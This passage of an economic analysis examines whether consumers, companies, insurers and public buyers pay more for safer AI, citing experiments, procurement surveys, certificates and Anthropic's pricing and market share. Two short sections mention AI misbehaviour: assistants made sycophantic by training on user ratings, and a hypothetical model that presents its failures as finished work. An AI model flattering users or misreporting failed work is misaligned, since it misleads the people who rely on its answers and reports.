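Errors are the easiest safety failure for buyers to see, so the market should work best there. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with 577 American adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams. Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, and saw a summary of how often it had failed. They then bid money the researchers had given them for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. Each success paid 50 cents.

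The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five, as the theory predicts. But the bids fell by less than the value of the tool. If it kept failing at the rate participants had seen, a chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents compared with 6 cents for the bids. People bid about 29% more for a tool that worked 80% more often.

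Part of this shortfall may be because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, after watching the tool respond to somebody else's, and so expected to do worse. If they expected to succeed only 60% as often as the tool had in the demonstration, the gap in value would shrink from 20 cents to 12, which is still twice the gap in the bids. Participants knew the error rate, had money at stake and stood to gain from accuracy themselves, but their bids reflected only part of the more reliable tool's extra value.

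The bids did not differ significantly depending on whether the tool failed on simple or complicated diagrams. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to deter people more, because such failures make a tool harder to predict.

### Trust decides whether people pay

Questions about trust come closer to measuring safety reputation. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about AI agents, systems that carry out a whole task rather than just advise on it. Participants typed in the most they would pay for an automated version of each of nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life such as travel, personal finance and emotional support.

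The median answer was $5 a month. About 31% of the answers were zero, and the highest was $5,000. An average means little when answers are this skewed, so the researchers looked separately at whether people would pay anything and, if so, how much.

Each additional point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with 52% higher odds of paying something each month. For a typical task, that is roughly a rise from 70% of people to 78%. Among those who would pay, trust had no significant relation to the amount. The savings people expected from the agent were related to both whether they would pay and how much, and each extra point of expected savings was associated with a payment about 15% larger.

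This would mean that a good safety reputation brings a developer more paying customers but doesn't let the developer charge each one more. The evidence about price is weaker than the evidence about customer numbers. People who distrust an agent but would still pay for it are unusual and probably want the task done very badly, so their high offers could hide a real effect of trust on price. The study also recruited people who already used AI, 62% of whom felt positive about it.

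"Trust" here meant trust that the agent would complete the task, which is closer to confidence in its competence than to a belief that it is safe. Privacy concern, measured separately, did not predict whether people would pay. People who worried more about privacy offered slightly more for a one-off service, possibly because tasks that involve private data, such as handling money, are also worth paying more for.

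Zou's survey offers a rough check on whether a trusted company attracts more paying customers. Respondents ranked the company behind Claude as more trustworthy than those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and 34% of Claude users had a paid plan, compared with 32% of ChatGPT users and 18% of Gemini users. But the two-point lead over ChatGPT is small enough to be chance, and it comes from plans that employers and schools provide. The share of users who had bought a plan for themselves was 23% for Claude and 25% for ChatGPT, the most popular assistant.

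Even a large lead would have shown little, because people have a motive to think well of a service they chose to pay for.

Zou's figures for people who had heard of a service but never used it reveal more about reputation. Among them, as of June 2026, 60% put Gemini in their top three for trust, 54% put ChatGPT there and 41% put Claude there, even though Anthropic has presented itself as the careful developer for years. Zou suggests that ChatGPT and Gemini benefit from the fame of OpenAI and Google. Among its own users, Claude's 76% was about level with ChatGPT's 78%. Claude stood out for its low figure among non-users, whom a safety reputation would have to win over.

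### Paying for an assistant that flatters

Users can also reward things that conflict with their own protection. In *PRISM-X*, 530 people from 52 countries talked with four assistants without knowing which was which, then made hypothetical bids for weekly subscriptions. Participants would pay $0.43 a week more for a model trained on their own past ratings than for the standard version of the same model, and $0.33 more for one trained on everybody's pooled ratings.

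The extra training also made the models more sycophantic (they flattered people and agreed with them too readily) and more likely to present themselves as a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with these traits, even after the researchers controlled for answer length. The trained models' answers were also longer and more specific, and specificity was the trait most strongly linked to ratings. The researchers compared the traits with ratings but not with bids, so it is unknown how much of the 43 cents was for flattery.

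An assistant that contradicts people when they are wrong is safer for them but may be harder to sell. The researchers note that these were short-term judgements, and that agreeing with users who are wrong may be harmful in the long term. A user can tell within a minute that an assistant is pleasant, but may need months to find out that its advice was bad.

### The missing price of public safety

No published study seems to have estimated what AI users would pay for public safety, whether through safeguards against misuse, an independent audit of a developer's precautions, or a lower risk of catastrophe. The closest is a choice experiment described in Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024), in which 833 Japanese adults chose between AI assistants that differed in transparency, user satisfaction, monthly cost and energy consumption. Participants cared more about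 transparency than about energy use or performance. Because lower energy use mostly benefits other people, this fits the theory that buyers put their own interests first, but saving energy is a very different benefit from protection against bioweapons.

Adding public safety to an experiment like Zou's would be a cheap way to test the theory directly. A fourth feature could be an outside auditor's confirmation that the assistant refuses to help with cyberattacks.

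Interpreting the answers would be harder. Some respondents would assume that an assistant with strict safeguards also refuses harmless requests, and rate it lower. Others might think the safeguards protect them from being hacked, and value them as private safety. Because respondents don't actually have to pay, many would probably choose the plan that makes them look like decent people. Experimenters can charge people real money for a product labeled as protecting against data leaks, but they can't sell anyone a slightly smaller chance of a global disaster.

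Economists have also estimated the value of avoiding catastrophe without surveying buyers. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. The paper argues that if the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP every year to reduce it could be justified.

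Developers might receive none of that $100,000 as a premium. If one person's choice of a more careful developer lowered the risk of catastrophe by one part in a trillion, then at $10 million a life, the choice would be worth a thousandth of a cent to that person and about $3,400 to the 340 million people of the United States combined. People who would not pay a dollar more for a safer subscription could therefore still offer large amounts in a survey about a tax, where everybody pays and the risk actually falls. Only their answer about the subscription would measure a safety premium.

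## What companies say they require when they buy AI

Companies are responsible for an AI system's mistakes in ways that individual subscribers are not. Several departments have a say in a company's purchase, and most of them can reject a product but not choose one.

### Getting through the review and winning the contract

Suppose an insurance company wants an AI assistant that summarises claims files. Its security team sends each vendor a questionnaire about who can see the data, where the vendor stores it and what happens after a security breach. Lawyers and privacy staff check that the intended use is legal and settle the data terms, such as whether the vendor may train models on the files and how soon it must delete them. The vendors that pass these checks run a pilot on a few hundred real files, and the claims department compares the results, the prices and how well each product works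 with the company's existing software. The contract comes last and sets out who pays if something goes wrong. The order varies, and large companies often run several of these steps at once.

A company buying AI can treat safety as a minimum requirement or give vendors points for it. Suppose an insurer requires an independent report on each vendor's security and a promise not to train on claims files. It then scores the vendors that qualify out of 100, with 60 points for accuracy in a pilot, 25 for price and 15 for fit with its software. Vendor A barely meets the two requirements and scores 81. Vendor B has far better defences and deletes every file after a day, but scores 80. Vendor C would have scored 90 but is excluded because it has no security report. A wins the contract because B's extra protection earns no points.

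A condition of entry therefore rewards a vendor for meeting the requirement but not for exceeding it, and only while some of its rivals fall short. Once every serious vendor has the report, it is an expense that gives none of them an advantage. If the insurer had reserved ten points for data protection, B would probably have won.

Accuracy is different because buyers measure it during the pilot. In a survey published by Fortune (2026), buyers had almost no tolerance for errors in finance, legal work and compliance, and wanted to see a product work on their own messy data before committing. A vendor can win a contract because its assistant makes fewer mistakes, but the buyer will probably call the reason "performance". Surveys that list performance and safety as separate reasons will therefore count some demand for private safety as demand for performance.

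### The reasons buyers give

The best-known surveys of corporate AI buyers come from investors. For *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Menlo Ventures (2024), a venture capital firm with a stake in Anthropic, asked American IT decision-makers why they moved to a new model. Security and safety narrowly came first. Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed a smaller group in July 2025 for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, and performance came first by a wide margin, according to figures in *Changing of the guard*, a report by the German technology news site heise.

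| | Menlo Ventures, autumn 2024 | Menlo Ventures, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 600 IT decision-makers at US companies with 50 or more employees | 150 technical decision-makers at companies with 5,000 or more employees and at start-ups that had raised at least $5 million |
| Security | 46% ("security and safety") | 22% ("security and compliance") |
| Price | 44% | 36% |
| Performance | 42% | 61% |

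Menlo surveyed different people in 2024 and 2025 and changed the wording, so the results don't show that companies stopped caring about safety within a year. The 2025 respondents were building AI applications, so they would notice a weak model every day, while a colleague may have dealt with the security review. The 2024 figures are also so close together that, with 600 respondents, chance could have decided their order. Menlo specifies who qualified for each survey but not how it found respondents.

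Only 11% of respondents to the 2025 survey, about 17 people, had left a vendor in the previous year. Another 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor, and 23% had not changed models.

The 2024 result seems to conflict with the rest of the same report, in which Menlo Ventures credits part of Anthropic's growth to companies that moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available. Both answers could still be honest, since a manager might mention security when remembering the security review, which a vendor must pass, and performance when remembering the pilot. Menlo's stake in Anthropic doesn't clearly favour either answer, because Anthropic was promoting both its reputation for caution and its strong coding model.

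How much buyers say price matters depends on what they are asked. In 2024, 44% of respondents gave price as a reason for changing the underlying model, but only 1% named it as a concern when choosing a finished application. Application buyers mentioned measurable value (30%) and fit with their industry (26%) far more often.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, runs a rival survey. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report answers from 100 executives at companies that had at least $500 million in annual revenue and were already using AI. An outside firm picked the executives from its own database of experts. Wang, Kahl and Xu disclose the OpenAI investment and warn that the sample was not random and may over-represent companies that are ahead in adopting AI.

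In that survey, 65% preferred to buy from established suppliers when they could, citing trust, integration with their existing systems and simpler procurement. "Trust" here seems to have little to do with how an AI model behaves. The established supplier that benefits most is Microsoft, whose products these companies already use and whose security and contracts their staff have presumably already approved. A start-up with a safer assistant would have to go through the whole review, which is also work for the buyer. Established suppliers therefore have an advantage much like a safety premium, but it comes from having already passed the review.

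Trust in AI developers as a group has also risen. About 80% of the executives were comfortable getting models directly from the developers, up from about 40% in March 2024. This helps OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with cloud companies and free models, but it doesn't give any of the three an advantage over the other two. Akerlof's analysis predicts this when buyers can judge only the average quality of the sellers' products.

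### What "safety" means in the surveys

Research firms that don't invest in AI developers also find security near the top of what buyers want, though most of these firms sell advice or marketing to technology vendors. In Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* (2026), 306 senior executives in 38 countries ranked security credentials and integration as their main priorities for AI agents. Futurum, another analyst firm, found that technical expertise (52%) and data handling and privacy (51%) ranked ahead of price (45%) among criteria for choosing an AI vendor. In EY's *Reimagining Industry Futures 2026* (2026), which had 1,590 respondents, security ranked first among the qualities businesses want in technology suppliers of all kinds.

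In all of these, safety means keeping the company's data from outsiders and obeying the law. When reliability comes up, it is usually as a reason projects fail. Menlo Ventures found that invented answers contributed to 15% of failed pilots and data privacy problems to 21%. The reported criteria don't include misuse by criminals or catastrophic risk.

The people who write buyers' questionnaires are employed to protect their company, so one would expect them to ask mostly about risks to it. An insurer has good reason to ask whether the assistant might leak a claimant's medical file, but almost no reason to ask whether the developer would notice another customer using the same model to plan a poisoning.

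In *‘AI Accountability’ tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools*, Jitterbit (2026) reports that 47% of companies call AI accountability the most important factor in evaluating AI tools. Accountability is a broad term, so this doesn't necessarily show a broad concern. Jitterbit also markets its own product as "accountable AI", and few managers would tell a pollster that accountability is unimportant.

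Foundry's *AI Priorities Study*, a December 2025 survey of 538 people involved in buying technology for their organisations, found that 49% were willing to pay more for new AI features in products they already had. When the same people listed the tools they were buying to build their own AI systems, 25% included tools for detecting bias or supporting ethical AI, which ranked eleventh of fourteen categories. Foundry, a technology publisher that sells marketing services to vendors, did not ask whether buyers would pay more for a safer version of the same product. The results are consistent with a market where buyers may pay more for extra capability but expect safety to be included.

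Some companies don't ask about AI at all, and requirements have little effect if nobody enforces them. *Enterprise AI Due Diligence*, an unsigned online guide, cites a 2025 survey of 136 organisations in which only 15% had clauses about AI in their vendor codes of conduct, and only 14% had audited at least half of their vendors.

### What vendors tell public buyers

Public agencies are probably more demanding buyers than companies because they are responsible for harm to residents as well as to themselves. They also buy under strict legal requirements on transparency, discrimination and liability, according to *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, a 2026 paper.

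Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied the GovAI Coalition in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026). The coalition is a group of more than 600 American public bodies, most of them state and local, and it asks AI vendors to fill in a "FactSheet" with 23 open questions. The researchers interviewed 19 vendors and officials and scored 39 completed sheets.

Vendors explained the purpose of their products fairly well, but 21 of the 39 sheets contained no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance without giving a number. Other vendors reported accuracy on private test data that nobody else could check, or answered the performance question by saying how much time their product saved. The researchers gave 22 sheets the lowest mark for their answers about training data.

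These vendors volunteered to fill in the form, so the typical vendor probably discloses less. Vendors told the researchers that they feared legal trouble and competitors, since the sheets are often public, and many treated the form as advertising. The coalition's review mostly checks that a sheet is complete, not that it is accurate, so a vague answer passes as easily as a precise one. A vendor that had spent heavily on testing for bias would gain little from saying so, because an official comparing two sheets could not tell its claim from an unsupported one. This weakens the incentive that, in theory, should lead good vendors to publish their results and force the others to follow.

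Agencies therefore fall back on certificates, such as a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses a supplier's security controls. Certificates are easy to check, but the researchers found nothing comparable for bias or model behaviour. Most vendors supported tougher evaluation, often because they hoped it would help them stand out. This suggests they see unmet demand, or at least hope for it.

Governments can also set requirements for how the models they buy behave. A presidential order of July 2025 required US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. These conditions concern political bias more than harm. A government buyer can even penalise a company for its safeguards, as when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 in a dispute over the company's limits on military use.

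### What a certificate certifies

The main international certificate for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. An auditor checks that the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and documented its tests. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares it with three alternatives. The lead author works for AIUC, the insurance start-up whose standard, AIUC-1, is one of the three, and so has an interest in the result.

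The standards differ in how they treat invented answers. Trout and colleagues report that ISO 42001 never mentions them. It requires an organisation to define and document how it verifies its systems, but it sets no level of accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework names the problem and suggests safeguards, but it is voluntary and offers no certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI focuses on cybersecurity. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards, such as showing users the sources of an answer, and certification depends on passing tests that an outside party repeats every quarter.

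Two companies can both hold an ISO 42001 certificate even if one company's assistant makes ten times as many mistakes as the other's. The certificate may help both companies pass a security review, and it may reflect real care, but it can't support a higher price for the better assistant. AIUC-1's tests produce scores, so it could do more if buyers saw those scores and not just the certificate. But it covers the product a company builds on a model, not the model's developer.

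Zeltser, a security specialist, points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses if they certified bad systems. This gives AIUC a real incentive to certify carefully, and the incentive is stronger the more of the risk AIUC keeps instead of passing to other insurers.

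### Promises to pay

A vendor can also make its safety claims believable by agreeing to pay when its product fails. Suppose a vendor promises an insurer $1,000 each time its assistant causes a wrong payment. If that happens once in 1,000 claims, the promise costs the vendor an average of $1 a claim. A rival whose assistant causes a wrong payment once in 100 claims would pay an average of $10 a claim, so it can't make the same promise at the same price. The buyer can then tell which assistant makes fewer wrong payments without testing either.

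Some vendors guarantee their AI's performance to customers. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured such guarantees since 2018, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which mapped 26 insurance products and exclusions from public documents. Armilla, a specialist in AI insurance, offers a product warranty that vendors use to stand out when selling to large companies. Such guarantees come closer than anything else in the procurement process to letting a vendor charge for reliability.

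Indemnities, in which the seller agrees to cover the buyer's losses from a particular kind of legal claim, are more common. In 2023, Google Cloud introduced one for intellectual property claims over what its AI produced. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises to business customers within a few months of Google's. Customers had wanted this protection, and competition spread it quickly, after which it no longer gave any of the four companies much of an advantage. This was a small race to the top, on a risk that customers could read about in the newspapers and would otherwise have had to pay for themselves.

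### Insurance

Insurers have so far mostly been deciding whether to cover AI at all, rather than how much less to charge for safer systems.

Many business insurance policies don't mention AI, so a company may find out whether it is covered only when it makes a claim. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add three ready-made exclusions to general liability policies, which cover injury or damage that a company causes to others. The Insurance Services Office, which is unrelated to the body behind ISO 42001, drafted them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes defamation) arising from generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury,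 and CG 35 08 applies to a company's products and completed work.

Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had filed to use these forms or their own equivalents by April 2026. By mid-2026, a review of state filings had found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states. But filings don't show how widely insurers use the exclusions, and Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer interviewed for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), said nobody would know that until policies came up for renewal.

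The insurance exclusions apply if generative AI caused the loss, so a company that chose an audited assistant and checked its work loses the same cover as one that did neither. Exclusions could still increase what companies will pay for safety, because a company that must bear its own losses has more to gain from avoiding them. But companies would have to know they had lost the cover, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warned brokers in November that most of their clients hadn't checked.

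A few specialist insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI risks. Leung and colleagues list policies of up to $50 million from AIUC, which requires its own audit, and up to $25 million from Armilla. Their list relies on insurers' public statements, which may differ from what the contracts cover. Trout and colleagues describe current AI policies as expensive, hard to get and far too small for the largest users.

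There is little evidence that insurers charge less to cover safer AI systems. Trout and colleagues argue that they should, and point out that nuclear insurers vary their prices by up to about 40% according to engineers' safety reports, while cyber insurers take up to 25% off for good security. For AI, the evidence consists of sales material. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that profiles start-ups for job-seekers, claims that AIUC ties its prices to audit results, but gives no prices. Kovrr's *Receive Up to a 20% Discount on Your AI Insurance Premium* advertises savings to companies that use Kovrr's risk-management software, but names no insurer that grants them. Insurance Thought Leadership, a trade publication, explains that when a technology company adds AI to a standard liability policy, the insurer bases the price on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, without assessing how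 the company's models behave.

Even a generous insurance discount would justify paying only slightly more for safer AI. If a company spent $2 million a year on AI and $200,000 a year insuring it, a safer product that cut the insurance bill by a quarter would save $50,000, enough to cover a 2.5% higher price for the AI.

The model's developer might not receive any of that. Three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply more than 80% of the models that businesses build on, so a fault in one model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day. To limit this risk, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by the underlying model, including its invented answers. Insurers would then reward a business for adding good checks around a model but not for choosing a model that needs fewer checks.

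### Ratings of the developers themselves

Several organisations grade AI developers on their safety practices. The best known is probably the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The highest grade in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index was a C+, for Anthropic. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper, describes a stricter system in which third parties would assess safety and security practices at the leading companies.

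None of the surveys above reports buyers using such ratings, though some buyers do want outside opinions. In a survey of AI buyers that CFOtech covered, 57% of organisations used industry analysts to draw up a shortlist, and 36% said that independent validation increased their confidence in a supplier. More of them valued clear explanations of how a product works (46%) and case studies with measurable results (41%). By validation, they probably meant validation of the product, not of its developer's plans for a catastrophe.

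The grades would also be hard to use. If a buyer had required at least a B in 2025, no vendor would have qualified. A buyer that accepted a C would have had to explain to its managers why a point or two on a campaign group's scale outweighed better results in a pilot. Ratings would be easier to use if an analyst firm included them in its vendor comparisons, or if an insurer or a regulator asked about them, because procurement forms already have a place for that information.

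## What companies pay for: prices, spending and market share

Anthropic is the obvious company to check for a safety premium. It has presented itself as the careful developer for years, its prices are near the top of the market, and its share of business customers has grown quickly.

Anthropic's executives say safety helps explain the growth. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, a Fortune profile, reports that Amodei sees "synergies" between safety research and the models companies want. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Amodei said. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask.

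Jensen was describing private safety, and Amodei probably was too. Kahn adds that many business customers find it harder to get Claude to give bioweapon instructions, reveal company secrets or produce hate speech. Some of this resistance is also private safety, because a bank can get bad press if its chatbot insults a customer.

The best outside support comes from Nick Johnston, who manages Salesforce's partnerships with technology companies. He told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Johnston has a reason to speak well of a partner, but his account is specific and concerns the regulated buyers who should care most.

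Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to Nolan's (2026) account of its stock-market prospectus, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Its third-quarter revenue was another $16.8 billion, Mowshowitz notes. Anthropic had 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000, according to the prospectus figures in Rijo (2026), *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

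Anthropic's growth and high prices could come from its reputation for safety or from having the best product for one very valuable task. When and where it gained its customers helps to separate the two explanations.

### When and where Claude gained ground

Anthropic had a reputation for caution before it was commercially successful. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it emphasized commercial products too much, but in mid-2023 fewer than 1% of the companies in one large sample were paying Anthropic, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026).

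The sample comes from Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and pays invoices for businesses. Ramp's AI Index uses these payments to show which AI companies its customers buy from. Ramp also sells a tool for managing AI spending, so it benefits when companies worry about AI costs, but it has no obvious reason to favour one developer over another.

| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
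|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 7% | – |
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| June 2026 | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Anthropic's share rose by 3.6 percentage points in March 2025, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. The month before, Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a first version of Claude Code, a tool that writes and tests software. The largest rise, from 24.4% to 30.6%, came in March 2026, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Cowork, a similar tool for office work, in January, but publicity from its dispute with the Pentagon, which began in February, may also have brought in customers. Anthropic first passed OpenAI in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

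OpenAI's share rose seven points between April and June, which looks odd because it barely moved in the following months. Ramp may have revised its data, so the April and June figures may not be comparable.

Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimate that Anthropic's share of company spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. They attribute Anthropic's rise to coding, not safety. They estimate that Anthropic had 54% of the market for coding models, compared with 21% for OpenAI, and they date its lead from the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. They work for Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic and could easily have used the report to promote the company's safety reputation. OpenAI has disputed Menlo's earlier estimates.

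Engineering teams also account for most business spending on AI in general. In October 2026 they made up 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian (2026). Companies pay an average of less than $75 a month for each employee who uses Claude's business plan for work other than coding, Rijo reports.

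Buyers seem to choose a model for each task, whereas a reputation for safety should help Anthropic about equally in coding, spreadsheets and design. Kahn reports that the design software company Figma picked Claude for a product that turns written instructions into working apps because Claude wrote better code, but kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, began using Claude in its office software because Claude handled Excel and PowerPoint better. That choice is stronger evidence of quality than a testimonial would be, because Microsoft had a financial reason to stay with OpenAI.

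Trust could still matter more in coding than elsewhere, because a coding agent can delete files or break a product. Companies might also shortlist models by capability, then use trust to choose between equally good ones. The timing doesn't rule out either possibility, but it makes it unlikely that safety could have produced the growth without the coding models, since Anthropic was known for safety years before it had many customers.

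### An identity premium?

In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Kharazian doubts that quality and price fully explain Anthropic's lead. He points out that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, does the same tasks more cheaply than Claude, and that switching between the two costs almost nothing. Claude also had outages. Yet by February 2026, according to VentureBeat, about 70% of first-time buyers choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI picked Anthropic.

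In *How did Anthropic do it?*, Kharazian suggests that a company's choice of AI may be becoming a signal of identity, like the message bubble colour that marks out iPhone owners. If so, some companies choose Anthropic because of what it stands for, and that is closer to a safety premium than anything in the coding figures.

But Kharazian reaches this explanation by elimination. The part of Anthropic's growth that price and benchmarks don't explain could have many other causes, such as a more pleasant writing style, better documentation or colleagues' recommendations. Even a real identity premium might have little to do with safety. People who buy a product because fashionable people use it will leave when the fashion changes, even if the product is as safe as before.

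Anthropic's reputation may also help it attract and keep staff. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that employees, many of whom joined for the safety mission, could leave if they came to think the company was abandoning it, Nolan reports. If the mission attracts good researchers who build better models, safety brings in revenue even if no customer cares about it. Buyers would be paying for capability, so this would not be a safety premium, but the developer would still benefit from being careful.

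### How few companies these figures describe

Ramp's index counts a business as a customer if it makes any payment to an AI company during the month, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). A firm with one $20 subscription therefore counts as much as a firm that spends millions. Benaich, an investor in AI companies, adds that the index covers only the more than 85,000 businesses in Ramp's own records.

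Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan. A hospital that buys Claude through Amazon pays Amazon, so Ramp may not see the purchase. If regulated companies tend to buy this way, the index leaves out many of the buyers with the strongest reasons to pay for safety.

Revenue is also very concentrated. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Those five customers' requirements could matter more to Anthropic than the opinions of thousands of small firms.

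Most of Anthropic's customers also pay OpenAI. In October, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Those shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. That is almost two thirds of Anthropic's customers. A company that kept paying both could move all its sensitive work from one developer to the other without changing the index.

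### Expensive tokens and cheap work

Anthropic's high list prices are weak evidence of a premium, because companies buy finished work, not tokens. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analysis for the financial data firm PitchBook, compared prices in July 2026. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8, while Meta charged $4.25 for Muse Spark 1.1, its cheap model.

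Rolfes then imagined a typical office task for an AI agent, which takes 60,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output per attempt. When an attempt fails, an employee spends about ten minutes sorting it out, at a cost of $17. If one attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p, and costs F when it fails, the average cost of a finished task is

(c + F × (1 − p)) / p

| Model | Cost of one attempt | Assumed success rate | Cost of a finished task |
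|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.60 | 90% | $2.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | $0.26 | 88% | $2.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | $0.13 | 75% | $5.83 |

Opus needs an average of 1.11 attempts per finished task, which cost $0.67 in tokens, and its failures cost another $1.89. Muse Spark needs 1.33 attempts, which cost $0.17 in tokens, but its failures cost $5.67. A company that chose Muse Spark for its lowest price per token would pay more than twice as much per finished task.

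The ranking depends on success rates that Rolfes assumed rather than measured. Muse Spark would match Opus if it succeeded 87.6% of the time. Rolfes notes that Gemini would be the cheapest if it were as reliable as Opus.

On these assumptions, the same formula implies that Anthropic could charge up to $3.55 per attempt for Opus, almost six times its actual price, and Opus would still be a better buy than Muse Spark. But Gemini would become the better buy if Opus cost more than about 66 cents, a 9% increase. Buyers may value reliability highly, but a seller can charge extra for it only to the extent that rivals can't match it.

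Reliability is a form of private safety, so one could call the higher price per token a small safety premium. The success rate depends on both safety and capability, so no one can say how much of the premium pays for each. Anthropic's reputation seems to add little to its prices, since OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, more than Anthropic charged for Opus.

How a model fails may affect a buyer's costs more than how often it fails. Rolfes notes that a failure costs almost nothing in internal drafting but hundreds of dollars if a wrong answer reaches a customer or a regulator. Suppose two models each cost 60 cents an attempt and succeed 90% of the time. One reports its failures, which then cost $17 each. The other presents its failures as finished work, and they cost $200 each because nobody catches them in time. On average, including failures, a finished task costs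 $2.56 with the first model and $22.89 with the second. The difference of about $20 per task is the value of the first model's honesty, which a buyer would miss by comparing only prices and success rates.

The formula also leaves out harm to anyone but the buyer, so F doesn't change if the same model helps a stranger write a computer virus.

Rolfes estimates that a leading model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens to run, which leaves Anthropic a gross margin of about 70% on Opus. OpenAI has a similar margin on Sol. In Klein and Leffler's theory, margins like these keep sellers honest. Meta loses money on every Muse Spark token it sells, so it has less to fear from losing those customers, though it also has to consider its advertisers.

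### Where companies stop paying for more

Companies will pay only so much more for a better model. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, which Kharazian considered the best model on the market, at about twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. In its first month, Fable made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent on its models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Sol made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Kharazian concluded that Fable's extra performance was not worth its price to most businesses.

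That may be only part of the explanation. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applied to Fable at the time, so some companies presumably stayed with an older model because of privacy rather than price. Ramp's spending figures don't show whether a company found Fable too expensive or its lawyers wouldn't allow it.

There are clearer signs that price matters. Rob Thomas of IBM told Kahn that its coding tool would not have been good enough without Claude, but would probably have been too expensive if built only on Claude. When the company behind Cursor, another coding tool, raised its prices in 2025 and partly blamed Anthropic, many users were angry. By June 2026 companies were complaining about the cost of AI generally, and Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) warned that Anthropic was especially exposed because it depended on business customers.

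Anthropic and OpenAI announced price cuts in late summer, and the average price businesses paid per million tokens dropped from $1.15 in March to $0.68, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). Part of the drop came from companies telling staff to use cheaper models by default.

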